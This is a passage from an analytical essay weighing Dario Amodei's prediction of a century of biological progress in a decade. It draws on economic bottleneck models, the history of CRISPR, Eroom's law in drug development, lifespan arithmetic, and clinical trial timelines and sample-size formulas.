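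These results depend on the assumption that intelligence and laboratories are complements, which means that each is most useful alongside the other and is a poor replacement for it. A more general formula lets that assumption vary:

Y = (0.5·Lᶿ + 0.5·Kᶿ)^(1/θ)

Setting θ to −1 gives the earlier formula. Economists also describe how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1/(1 − θ). Starting again from L = K = 1, more intelligence has these effects:

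| How well the inputs replace each other | θ | σ | Output with 10 times the intelligence | Output with unlimited intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all, like planes and pilots | −∞ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Poorly | −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| A little better | −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 4 |
| Well enough to remove the ceiling | 0 | 1 | 3.2 | No limit |
| Perfectly | 1 | ∞ | 5.5 | No limit |

There is a ceiling whenever σ is below 1. At exactly 1 the ceiling disappears, but returns still diminish, and getting ten times the output takes a hundred times the intelligence. (The formula becomes the square root of L times K in that case.)

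### Why some economists think the limits bind harder

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Northwestern University economist Benjamin Jones took up Amodei's phrase and tried to quantify it. He treats research as a set of tasks, some for people and some for machines. In his model, the speed-up depends on the share of tasks AI can do, how well it does them, and θ, which measures how much the slow tasks hold back the rest.

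About a third of research spending goes on things other than labour. If AI made everything in that third infinitely productive, research would go 2.25 times as fast with θ at −1. Removing a third of the work makes research 1.5 times as fast, as in Amdahl's law. The laboratory also saves a third of its budget, and spending this on the remaining tasks gives another factor of 1.5. But much of that third is microscopes, buildings and materials that AI can't replace. If AI could take over only half of that third, research would go 1.44 times as fast.

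The gains become much larger when AI does human tasks as well. In the same model, infinitely productive machines could make research up to 4 times as fast if they did a quarter of those tasks, 9 times as fast if they did half, and 225 times as fast if they did nine-tenths. Jones concludes that, with θ at −1, powerful AI would not make research ten times as fast if computers could do less than half of human research tasks.

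Amodei's virtual biologist could direct the people who do the remaining tasks, but a technician following its instructions would still spend an afternoon at the bench. For Jones's purposes, that bench work remains a human task unless a robot takes it over.

The value of θ is therefore crucial, and the evidence for it is indirect. Jones cites his earlier study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which covered hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found θ below zero in all of them, with a median of about −1. But they estimated θ from differences between the people on a team, so the result may not hold for AI and laboratories. Jones, an economist, also notes that his computer takes a minute to invert the matrix for one large statistical analysis, which would take him a lifetime by hand. Yet economists have not begun to understand the economy dramatically faster.

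Charles Jones, a Stanford economist, applies similar reasoning to the whole economy. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he writes that people now have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive, because someone still has to decide which matrix to invert. He calls such remaining tasks weak links. The idea owes something to the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after rubber seals called O-rings failed in the cold. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) explains that the accident partly inspired an economic model in which the most fragile or least replaceable part of a process limits the whole.

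Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate what would happen if AI made a third of the economy infinitely productive, roughly the share that goes to cognitive labour. With σ at 0.3, their preferred value, total output would rise by less than a fifth. It would rise by half with σ at 0.5, more than triple with σ at 0.75, and have no limit with σ at 1. They have some good evidence that σ is below 1. Computing power has grown enormously since 2000, but computers' share of income in American business has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0%. If computers could easily replace the other things businesses need, their share should have risen as they became cheaper.

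Jones and Tonetti also simulate future growth. If AI continues the pattern of automation since 1950, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than they would be with constant growth. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040 and income becomes infinite by about 2060, unless people always have to do some of the essential tasks. Income can't be infinite, so this result is best read as showing that growth keeps accelerating. Both simulations depend on estimates of past automation that the two economists got by asking ChatGPT, a step they call "heroic".

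None of this directly contradicts Amodei on biology, because economic output is a poor measure of scientific progress. Conversable Economist suggests that decades of extra healthy life could matter more to people than AI's effect on growth. But new ideas must reach people to help them, and EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, a reply to the "country of geniuses" image, argues that these ideas will still face barriers to implementation. It also notes that the world has already added a great many researchers. Growth per person in the United States has still stayed near 2% a year for 150 years.

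Research may also get harder as it advances, because scientists tend to find the easier ideas first. Benjamin Jones cites evidence of this for economic growth and computer chips. A burst of research by AI could therefore speed up progress a lot in its first years and less afterwards, even if no laboratory ran short of equipment.

### Why others expect the limits to loosen sooner

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, and the researcher Carl Shulman are among those who expect faster change. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement to how seriously economists take weak links. But an optimist can accept that weak links exist and still deny that people or slow equipment will remain the weak links for decades.

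Bayesian Investor takes roughly this position in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026). He found much of a talk by Charles Jones sensible, but expects the economy to be growing by at least 30% a year by 2040 because he thinks automation will come earlier than Jones allows. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. The same happens in Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation. The two sides could agree on the equations and still disagree by decades about when the last important tasks will be automated.

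The evidence is mixed. The time horizons that METR measures are lengthening quickly, which supports the optimists' view of computer-based work, but they are weak evidence of how soon machines will be able to repair a cooling system or handle a delicate tissue sample.

The economists' models also usually hold σ constant, but it may change. *GATE* (2025), which describes a model of AI automation, uses one fixed number for how well AI and human labour replace each other. The paper describes this as a simplification and the real relationship as likely to change over time. Software can already get a sharper image out of a cheap microscope, so intelligence can partly replace equipment. If AI finds many more substitutions like this, estimates of σ based on past data will be too low.

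Robots are the most direct way to loosen the limits. Anthropic expects that capable robots might quickly follow self-improving AI. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* suggests that, for now, scaling up AI-driven research may depend on developing and building custom robots for laboratory work. DeBardeleben thinks automated laboratories, where AI chooses and runs each experiment, are most useful when specimens, procedures and instruments can be standardized. They help less with field expeditions, large facilities or observations that can't be repeated. A robot that works all night removes the overnight wait for a technician, but cells still take just as long to grow.

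Simulation can make some experiments unnecessary. If a reliable simulation rules out nine in ten candidate materials, a laboratory can spend all its time on the rest. But *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* warns that simulations are often crude approximations, and DeBardeleben adds that researchers need real-world measurements to know where to trust them. Simulation should therefore help most in fields with good theories and plenty of data, rather than in the poorly understood fields where scientists would most like to avoid experiments.

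Parallel work can shorten even a chain of dependent experiments, but it requires more tests. Suppose a chemist wants to find the lowest temperature at which a reaction works, out of 1,024 possible settings. Testing one setting at a time and halving the range after each result takes ten rounds. Running 31 tests per round takes only two. That is 62 tests instead of 10, which may be well worth it if a round takes a month. Doing everything in a single round takes 1,023 tests. The chemist must also know the possible settings in advance. When each result suggests an experiment that nobody had thought of, more laboratories can't eliminate all the waiting.

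Better AI should also help people choose which experiments to run and interpret the results. DeBardeleben considers this a serious objection to his view that choosing and checking will become the bottlenecks. He replies that a limit remains wherever a task needs something reasoning can't supply, such as a measurement nobody has made.

Some fields hardly need such measurements. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, contrasts drug discovery and chip design, which require physical tests, with software, where AI can go from idea to test thousands of times without a physical experiment. Parts of mathematics are similar. DeBardeleben gives the example of a public table with 126 entries, which lists the largest known networks that meet certain conditions. Between January and 7 October 2026, contributors broke records in the table 192 times, improving 80 of the entries. This burst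 came as AI systems for such problems were arriving, though he doesn't claim that AI caused it, and the data for earlier years are incomplete.

The limits on AI research are harder to judge, because its experiments run on computers but those computers are scarce. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) found that computing power and research labour were strong substitutes in one model and strong complements in another that accounted for the growing size of the most advanced experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) counts both computing power and human labour among the possible bottlenecks.

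## The argument for a century of biology in ten years

Biology is the field for which Amodei puts a number on the returns to intelligence. He calls his prediction, fifty to a hundred years of progress in five to ten, the compressed 21st century. Amodei gets there in five steps:

1. AI will do nearly everything a biologist does, including designing and directing experiments.
2. About one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of progress in biology.
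3. With many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as fast.
4. Most of them don't depend on one another, so researchers can pursue many at once.
5. Everything else in biology and medicine mostly follows from them.

At ten times the usual rate, biology would make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. Biologists have since disputed much of the reasoning, and their strongest evidence is against the claim that everything else follows from the major discoveries.

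### The virtual biologist

Amodei acknowledges that many biologists have long doubted that AI would do much for them. They accept that it can analyse their data better, but they say that biology lacks good data and that AI can't produce more data or improve bad data. Amodei had this problem himself when he worked on measuring proteins. He collected a huge amount of data that still didn't show which types of cell the proteins were in, or which part of the cell.

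He replies that these biologists are picturing a tool for data analysis, which he calls the most common misconception about his argument. The virtual biologist he has in mind would also produce new data, by directing experiments and inventing new ways to measure things.

Biologists in 2026 have mostly been using AI for more modest work. Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026) describes Claude agents helping with analysis, annotation and coordination, tasks that can stretch research projects into years. Jonah Cool, who runs Anthropic's life-sciences partnerships, said Amodei's essay had inspired him. A month later David Ricks, chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly, said AI was "not particularly good" at solving biology or chemistry problems, according to Angelo's *Tech giants see a cure for cancer in AI* (2026). Models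 have improved since, and Amodei's claim is about powerful AI, so Ricks's criticism bears more on when a virtual biologist will arrive than on what one could do.

Laboratory work may be a more lasting problem. *Levers for Biological Progress*, McCarty's November 2024 reply to Amodei, quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory spent six months finding out why a project was failing. A chemical was leaching out of a rubber gasket and interfering with a reaction. To find the cause, a robot would have had to notice an oily film in the dish. In Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon*, from August 2026, Jacob Kimmel, who co-founded the longevity company NewLimit, says that bench work requires many small decisions based on faint signals, and that engineers can't yet build anything like the human hand.

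A virtual biologist could have people do this work instead of waiting for better robots, but it would soon run short of people. McCarty puts the number of life-science researchers in the United States at more than 500,000. If a million copies of an AI each needed one technician, they would need up to twice that many people.

### The discoveries that matter most

Most of Amodei's examples are ways to measure or change one thing precisely in a living system where thousands of other things are happening. CRISPR lets biologists edit a chosen gene. Optogenetics makes a neuron fire when light shines on it. CAR-T therapy reprograms a patient's immune cells to attack cancer. He also lists genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines, several kinds of microscope and a few ideas, such as the germ theory of disease. The future advances he suggests include more selective gene editing and enough control over stem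 cells to regrow tissue.

Many scientists share Amodei's view that tools come first. In a footnote, he quotes the biologist Sydney Brenner, who said that progress depends on new techniques, new discoveries and new ideas, "probably in that order". Markov Bio tells the history of biomedical research through its experimental tools, arguing that tools limit which concepts scientists can form, and vice versa.

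The figure of more than half is harder to assess, because biological progress has no unit and because the figure depends on how one divides the credit. Tools drive nearly all progress if one credits CRISPR with everything biologists have done with it, but a much smaller share if one credits that later work to the thousands of people who did it.

### How long discoveries wait

Amodei thinks that more talent would speed up these discoveries at least tenfold. A tiny number of researchers make them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. Many began as small projects or afterthoughts, so huge budgets can't be the main requirement. Many could also have come years earlier. His main example is CRISPR, part of a bacterial immune system. He writes that scientists had known about it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

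The history of CRISPR supports him less than he suggests. In 1987 Japanese researchers noticed odd repeated sequences in a bacterium's DNA but didn't know what they were for. In 2005 three groups separately reported that the stretches between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses, which pointed to an immune system. They could see the match because other scientists had by then sequenced many viruses and published the results. Experiments confirmed the immune function in 2007, and in 2012 two groups showed that they could aim the system's cutting protein at a DNA sequence of their choice. For most of those 25 years, even a genius would have lacked the necessary data. After scientists understood what CRISPR did, the wait was more like five to seven years.

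Some of the delay was still avoidable. Francisco Mojica, who led one of the 2005 groups, spent over a year trying to publish his finding while journals rejected it. A smarter scientific community might also have sequenced more viruses sooner.

Several groups often make the same discovery at about the same time. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. This pattern suggests that missing prerequisites often delay discoveries, and that once those prerequisites exist, several people can take the next step. More talent would shorten only the time between the prerequisites and the discovery.

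Amodei believes that hundreds of major discoveries are waiting for someone to make them. A rule from the study of queues gives a rough check. If λ discoveries become possible each year, and each waits W years on average before someone makes it, the number waiting is

N = λ·W

If one discovery becomes possible each year and is made 25 years later, the backlog is about 25 discoveries, or six if the wait is six years. AI making ten discoveries a year would use up a backlog of 25 in less than three years. After that, it could make discoveries only as fast as they became possible.

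The rule assumes that the queue's length stays steady. Hundreds of discoveries could be waiting if new tools create opportunities faster than people can use them. McCarty gives some reason to think so when he writes that biologists can now read far more DNA than they can understand. Each discovery by AI would also make others possible. But the more the argument relies on this, the less it can assume that discoveries are independent.

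Some famous advances clearly depended on earlier work. mRNA vaccines needed a form of mRNA that didn't set off a harmful immune reaction, and tiny fat particles to carry it into cells. Amodei treats AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as a proof of principle, and he is right that it shows what AI can do. In July 2021 DeepMind released predicted shapes for every protein in the human body, and Transformer reports that people had needed about fifty years to do half of that work. But AlphaFold learned from the shapes measured over those decades, and could hardly have worked without them.

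His other two reasons are weaker. People remember the small projects that succeeded and forget the ones that failed, so the successes alone don't show whether ingenuity or the number of attempts mattered more. And scientists who make one great discovery attract better students and more money, which would help them make another even if the first was luck.

Emilia Javorsky (2026), a physician-scientist at the Future of Life Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI, says in *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer* that there is already an oversupply of brilliant scientists in biology. In her experience of developing therapies, intelligence was "definitely not the bottleneck". The institute's *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer* lists the complexity of biology, poor data and badly aligned incentives as the problems she considers more important. Amodei could reply that there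 can be a surplus of scientists and still a shortage of the few who make the major discoveries. If those few are exceptional, a million copies of one of them would be worth more than another million average researchers.

### Whether everything else follows

Even a tenfold increase in major discoveries gives a tenfold speed-up only if the rest of biology keeps pace. Suppose that major discoveries account for a share f of progress and come k times as fast, while everything else continues as before. The overall speed-up is

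S = f·k + (1 − f)

With f at 0.5 and k at 10, S is 5.5. If major discoveries drive 80% of progress, S rises to 8.2. But the formula treats major discoveries and other work as separate sources of progress. If every advance needs both, and each takes half the time, Amdahl's law applies and the speed-up is only 1.8.

| What happens to the other half of progress | Overall speed-up | Progress in 5 years | Progress in 10 years |
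|---|---|---|---|
| It also goes ten times as fast | 10 | 50 years | 100 years |
| It continues separately at the old pace | 5.5 | 28 years | 55 years |
| Every advance still needs it, at the old pace | 1.8 | 9 years | 18 years |

CRISPR shows how slow this other work can be. Laboratories worldwide took up the technique almost immediately after the 2012 experiments, but regulators first approved a treatment based on it eleven years later, in late 2023.

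The best evidence against a tenfold speed-up comes from Jack Scannell, a former neuroscientist and investment analyst who now runs a biotech company. In an essay for the OECD, Scannell points out that DNA sequencing, computational chemistry and many other research tools came into wide use or became vastly cheaper between 1950 and 2010. These are the kind of discoveries Amodei has in mind, but over the same period the number of new drugs that US regulators approved per billion dollars of research spending, after inflation, fell roughly a hundredfold, halving about every nine years. Scannell and his colleagues named the trend Eroom's law. Eroom is Moore spelled backwards, after Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

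The causes of Eroom's law are only partly scientific. In *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, an interview with Lubroth, Scannell gives four. New drugs have to beat the good, cheap drugs doctors already prescribe. Society has become less willing to accept risks to patients. Companies got into the habit of solving problems by spending more. They also overestimated how much molecular biology and mass screening would improve a drug's chances of working in people. Scannell also says the number of drugs per dollar stopped falling around 2010 but has not started to rise.

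Annual drug approvals look better than approvals per dollar spent, but they have not risen dramatically. Charles River, a company that does research for drug developers, lists 20 novel drugs approved in the United States in 2005 and 46 in 2025. But 2005 was a poor year, and regulators had approved 53 in 1996. Century of Bio's *AI Versus Eroom's Law* puts the usual figure at around 50 a year. Meanwhile, Fierce Biotech's *Biopharma R&D pipeline shrinks for 1st time in 30 years* reports that the number of drugs in development worldwide rose from 5,995 in 2001 to 23,875 in 2025, then fell slightly, partly because the data company Citeline changed how it counts them.

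Scannell estimates that about 90% of drug projects fail in people, presumably after working fairly well in early tests in mice and cells. Scannell thinks the main problem is that laboratory models of disease, such as mice bred to have something like Alzheimer's, poorly predict what will happen in patients. Roland (2026) reports in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* that success rates across the industry are still only holding steady, apart from an early sign of improvement in programmes that use AI.

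A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a company tests N candidate drugs in a laboratory model and picks the one with the best score. If the scores have a correlation of ρ with the drugs' effects in patients, the chosen drug's expected effect is

Q = ρ·z(N)

Here z(N) is how far the best of N candidates stands above the average, in standard deviations, if the scores follow a bell curve. It is about 3.9 for 10,000 candidates and 4.9 for a million. With a correlation of 0.4, testing a million candidates instead of 10,000 raises Q from 1.5 to 1.9. Raising the correlation to 0.5 while still testing 10,000 has the same effect. When Lubroth suggested to Scannell that a gain of 0.1 in correlation is worth a hundredfold increase in screening, Scannell broadly agreed. He said that training AI on data from poor models "simply increases the number of wrong answers you can generate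 per second".

Biologists struggle to build better models because they often don't understand the disease, or even the cell. On the podcast *Hard Drugs*, Dattani and Trefethen discussed a post by the biologist Claus Wilke, who wrote that "we still can't predict much of anything in biology." McCarty gives the example that nobody can reliably predict whether *E. coli*, the bacterium biologists have studied most, will make a working protein from a plant gene moved into it. When researchers deleted an important gene, Akt1, in mice, about 40% died soon after birth and the rest seemed entirely normal. Cancer is harder still. Transformer notes that the word covers more than 200 diseases, and that measuring what is in a tumour's cells kills them, so researchers can't use those measurements to watch the cells evolve.

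A good reply is that a laboratory model that predicted what happens in patients would itself be a major discovery, and Amodei expects AI to help develop better animal and cell models. Scannell is enthusiastic about companies that start with realistic biology and then use AI to get more out of it. He also blames incentives for some of the neglect of better models. A company that pays for a better model can't stop rivals from copying what it learns, and an academic gains more from an exciting false result than from years of checking whether a mouse model resembles the human disease. AI doesn't have an academic career, so it could do much of this tedious work.

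It would still need results from patients to compare with the models. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* points out that developers train most AI for drug discovery on data from cells and animals, which capture human biology imperfectly. Martin Borch Jensen, the founder of Gordian Biotechnology, told Transformer that AI would hit a bottleneck on any question that needs data researchers can't collect at scale. Existing records may not help much. The chemist Derek Lowe has written about piles of data that nobody knows how to clean up, if they can be cleaned up at all.

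Scannell calls the wilder forecasts for AI in drug research "preposterous". Others in the field are more hopeful but don't commit to a deadline. Eric Kelsic, who runs Dyno Therapeutics, told Transformer that AI would not cure cancer by itself but would "absolutely" be a critical part of how people cure all disease.

### Later progress may cost more

Amodei measures progress in years of human research, and the later years may take much more work than the earlier ones. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that it now takes more than 18 times as many researchers to keep doubling the density of computer chips as it did in the early 1970s. They also found research effort rising and research productivity falling across a range of industries, products and firms. Clancy reviews their evidence alongside other studies in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* and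 broadly reaches the conclusion in his title.

Suppose biologists had to increase their total effort by 4% a year just to keep progress steady. A century of progress would then require about 1,240 times this year's effort. Fitting it into ten years would take 124 times this year's effort every year, compared with ten times if research stayed equally hard. Fitting half a century of progress into ten years would take 15 times. Powerful AI might supply 124 times as much thinking, but laboratories are unlikely to multiply that much in a decade.

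Research may not get harder for AI at the same rate, however. People must study longer as knowledge accumulates, while every copy of a trained model starts with what the model has learned. New tools can also make old problems easy. McCarty notes that the cost of sequencing a human genome fell from $100 million in 2001 to $700 by 2021. The price of making DNA also fell, from about $20 per letter in 2000 to about ten cents, but it has levelled off or even risen since 2020.

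### Why not a century in one year

Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, which he admits may sound absurd, but he is very sceptical about 100 years in one. These views seem inconsistent at first, since 1,000 years in ten and 100 years in one are both a hundredfold speedup.

The difference is delay. Some experiments have to follow one another, and Amodei thinks no amount of intelligence can remove all of these rounds. Suppose that new research takes d years to produce its first results, and that after this the results arrive at a rate of r years' worth of progress per year. Progress after t years is then

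P = r·(t − d)

If the delay d is two years and the rate r is 125, ten years bring 1,000 years of progress, but the first year brings none. Running more projects in parallel increases r without reducing d.

Even short rounds of experiments add up. McCarty writes that copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells, a step in nearly every molecular biology experiment, takes up to a week. Human cells divide about once a day. Asimov Press' *The Magic of Fast Feedback Loops* describes biology as the main example of a field that has yet to speed up the cycle of trying something and seeing what happens.

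McCarty suggests that biologists could shorten the rounds by replacing *E. coli*, which divides about every 20 minutes, with a salt-marsh bacterium that divides every 9.4 minutes, or by finding ways to copy genes without living cells. Amodei adds that AI could reduce the number of rounds by designing better experiments and learning more from each.

The formula has a single delay at the start, which suits independent projects but not a chain of discoveries, where every link has its own delay. Biologists worked out the structure of DNA in 1953, learned to cut and join DNA in the early 1970s, found a fast way to read it in 1977, sequenced the first whole bacterium in 1995, found that CRISPR sequences matched viral DNA in 2005 and used CRISPR as a gene editor in 2012. Each link relied on earlier ones, and a new one came roughly every ten years. If every link takes at least a year however clever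 the researchers are, a century of such progress takes at least ten years, which just fits Amodei's prediction. A thousand years of it would take at least a hundred, and fitting it into ten would require AI to complete each link in about five weeks. His 1,000-year suggestion therefore depends on long chains being rare or avoidable, and the history of CRISPR, his favourite example, counts against that.

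### The predictions

Amodei pictures the result by asking what "10 CRISPRs and 50 CAR-Ts" would make possible. He says his list of predictions is not based on a rigorous method and will almost certainly be wrong in the details.

| Prediction | Existing trend | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease | Enormous progress in the 20th century | Fast-evolving, drug-resistant infections |
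| At least 95% fewer cancer cases and deaths | Death rates falling about 2% a year | Rare and difficult cancers |
| Prevention or cure of most genetic disease | Embryo screening and early gene editing | Conditions that affect cells throughout the body |
| Prevention of Alzheimer's | Little so far; the cause is still unclear | Damage that has already happened |
| Much better treatment of heart disease, diabetes and obesity | Heart disease deaths down by more than half; effective new weight-loss drugs | Not specified |
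| Cure or prevention of most mental illness | No measured trend given | Conditions linked to the brain's structure |
| A human lifespan of 150 | Life expectancy nearly doubled in the 20th century | Possibly a biological limit |

He also expects "biological freedom", meaning that people will control their weight, appearance and reproduction. He leaves out copying a human mind into a computer, which he thinks is possible in principle but unlikely within the ten years.

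The predictions about infectious disease and heart disease are closest to existing trends, since both would complete progress that is already well under way. The cancer prediction is further from its trend than Amodei's wording suggests. A fall of 2% a year reduces the death rate by 64% in 50 years and by 87% in 100. Reaching 95% takes about 148 years, so AI would have to do more than compress a century of the present trend. Much of the past decline also came from people giving up smoking, which better biology can't repeat. Outcomes for some cancers have barely improved, despite the average decline. Javorsky, whose father died of oesophageal cancer, found that its five-year survival rate was 20% when he was diagnosed and 21.9% fourteen years later.

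For mental illness, Amodei expects progress from four directions: new drugs and genetics, precise measurement and control of neurons, theories of the brain that borrow from AI, and better behavioural treatment, perhaps with an AI coach. He thinks these would probably lead to cures or prevention for most mental illness within a century even without AI. His argument depends mostly on that assumption, and he says he isn't an expert in psychiatric disease. Scannell, who trained in neuroscience, told Lubroth that genomics had not yielded much for psychiatric drugs when he last looked. He said many of the important drugs act on lots of targets at once, and their effects on people don't follow from those targets in any simple way.

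*Only a Constellation of Stars* (Reid, 2026) traces 55 years of similar promises from respected institutions and finds that most led to real but mundane progress. In August 2026, Amodei wrote that the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they "haven't yet delivered on our big promises", as Transformer reported. Powerful AI does not exist yet, so the lack of cures so far does not test his prediction.

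### A lifespan of 150

Amodei's boldest prediction is that the human lifespan will double. He reasons that life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the 20th century, so another century's progress could double it again. At Davos in January 2025 he said that a doubling was "not at all crazy", and that with AI it might take five to ten years, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*.

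But life expectancy at birth is an average, and early deaths lower it a lot. If a quarter of people die at age one and the rest at 60, life expectancy is about 45. Preventing the early deaths raises it to 60 without anyone living past 60. Much of the gain in the 20th century came from preventing early deaths. In 1900 infectious disease caused about a third of deaths in the United States, as OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow’s Cures* (2026) notes, and many of the victims were children. American life expectancy at birth rose by about 30 years over the century, from 47 to 77, while the number of years a 65-year-old could expect to live rose by only about six, from about 12 to about 18.

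Medicine can't repeat the gain from preventing early deaths. If no American died before 65, and people over 65 lived as long as they do now, life expectancy would be about 85.

Curing the diseases of old age one at a time would not get to 150 either. An adult's risk of dying doubles roughly every eight years. Halving the risk at every age therefore adds only about eight years of life, since a 78-year-old would then face the risk that a 70-year-old faces today. Going from 80 to 150 in this way means gaining 70 years, so medicine would have to divide the risk by

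2^(70/8) ≈ 430

Slowing ageing itself is more promising. If people aged half as fast, a 150-year-old would be about as healthy as a 75-year-old is now.

Amodei accepts that slowing ageing is a different task from preventing childhood deaths. He relies on the trend anyway, because smooth trends in complicated things are usually the sum of very different parts. He also points out that some turtles live for 200 years, and says that existing drugs increase the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50%. The same percentage gain on a life expectancy of 75 would give people 94 to 113 years, which would be extraordinary but well short of 150.

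Testing a treatment for ageing takes a long time because researchers have to wait for the animals or people to grow old. Kimmel told Transformer that researchers have no practical way to scale up measurements of primate lifespan. Amodei proposes finding biomarkers, such as chemicals in the blood, that reliably show how fast a person is ageing, so that researchers could judge a treatment in months. Checking that a biomarker predicts a longer life would itself take years, and he concedes in a footnote that people might double the human lifespan within the decade without yet being able to know it.

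## Clinical trials, regulators and other human limits

A treatment that AI discovers still has to go through human trials before doctors can prescribe it. In 2025, the median time from a drug's first trial to its approval was ten years, according to IQVIA's *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026). At that pace, a drug that entered trials on the day powerful AI arrived would be approved at the end of Amodei's ten years. He expects closer to one year per drug, which would leave time for a few attempts.

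### From candidate to approval

A company first tests a new drug in cells and animals. In the United States, it then applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to begin trials in people, which usually come in three phases. In Phase III, researchers assign patients at random to the new drug or a comparison treatment, so any difference between the groups must come from the drug or chance. The company sends the results to a regulator, such as the FDA or the European Medicines Agency (EMA).

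| Stage | Usual size | Main question | Typical length | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 20 to 100 people | Is it safe, and at what dose? | Several months | 47% |
| Phase II | Up to several hundred patients | Does it seem to work? | Several months to 2 years | 28% |
| Phase III | 300 to 3,000 patients | Do the benefits outweigh the harms? | 1 to 4 years | 55% |
| Review | No new patients | Does the evidence justify approval? | 6 to 10 months | 92% |

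The sizes and lengths follow the FDA's general guide. The success rates cover 2014 to 2023 and come from Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* Of every 100 drugs that enter Phase I, 47 get through it, 13 get through Phase II and 7 get through Phase III. Multiplying all four rates gives 6.7%, the lowest figure in these analyses. Norstella attributes the decline partly to companies taking on harder diseases and partly to early biological measurements that let them abandon weak drugs sooner.

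The stages add up to less than ten years because companies often run several trials within a phase and then wait before starting the next.

### Where the time goes

Recruiting patients takes up much of a large trial's time. *Changes in key recruitment performance metrics from 2008–2019* (Brøgger-Mikkelsen, Zibert and colleagues, 2022) found that company-sponsored Phase III trials completed between 2016 and 2019 lasted a median of 28 months. Recruitment took a median of 18 months among the trials that reported it. That leaves roughly ten months for treating and following the last patients, although the two medians come from different sets of trials. The typical trial had 64 sites, and the typical site enrolled six people. Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026) reports that recruitment time rose from 14.9 months in 2024 to 16.3 in 2025.

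The wait for outcomes depends on the disease. A painkiller that works does so within hours, but researchers testing whether a cancer drug extends life have to wait to see how long patients live.

Paperwork is easier to shorten. *Assessment of North American Clinical Research Site Performance* examined nine large cardiovascular trials that began enrolling between 2004 and 2012. The median site took 255 days to start up. Regulatory approval took a median of 132 days and signing a contract took 143, though the two can overlap. The fastest tenth of sites started up in a median of 106 days, so much of the delay was probably avoidable. In Germany, applying to the ethics committee and the regulator took 21 months for one pancreatic cancer trial, according to *Failure of a Multi-Centric Clinical Trial Investigating Neoadjuvant Radio-Chemotherapy*.

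Companies also lose time between trials while they analyse results, find money and decide what to do next. *Global Trends in R&D 2025* (Roland, 2025) reports that these gaps typically added 17 months to a drug's development in 2024. *Global R&D Trends 2026* (IQVIA Institute, 2026) reports that they grew by another three months in 2025. AI could plausibly save a lot of time on the gaps and the paperwork, somewhat less on recruitment, and very little on the wait for outcomes.

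### Drugs that barely work

Amodei thinks bureaucracy delays trials unnecessarily, but he attributes much of their slowness to the drugs being tested. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has significant side effects, so researchers need a huge trial to tell whether it is worth taking.

A standard formula gives the number of patients. Suppose a trial compares two equal groups, and let d be the difference the drug makes, measured in standard deviations of the outcome (a measure of how much patients vary). The number needed in each group is

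n = 2·(1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 16/d²

The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false positive at 5%. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d if there is one. Because d is squared, a drug with half the effect needs four times as many patients.

In the trials that Brøgger-Mikkelsen and colleagues studied, the median recruitment rate was 20 people a month in the latest period. The table applies that rate to trials of different sizes, with an assumed year of follow-up for each patient.

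| Effect, d | Patients per group | Months to recruit both groups | Total length in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,600 | 160 | 172 |
| 0.2 | 400 | 40 | 52 |
| 0.5 | 64 | 6 | 18 |
| 0.8 | 25 | 2.5 | 14.5 |

Raising the effect size from 0.2 to 0.8 cuts the number of patients needed by a factor of 16 but makes the trial only 3.6 times as fast, because follow-up still takes a year. In practice the speedup would be smaller, since big trials use more sites and so recruit faster.

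The formula supports Amodei's argument most strongly for diseases that nobody can treat well now. The effect d is the improvement over the comparison treatment, and where a good treatment exists, doctors usually can't ethically give patients a placebo instead. An excellent AI-designed drug would therefore make it harder to prove that the next drug for the same disease was better.

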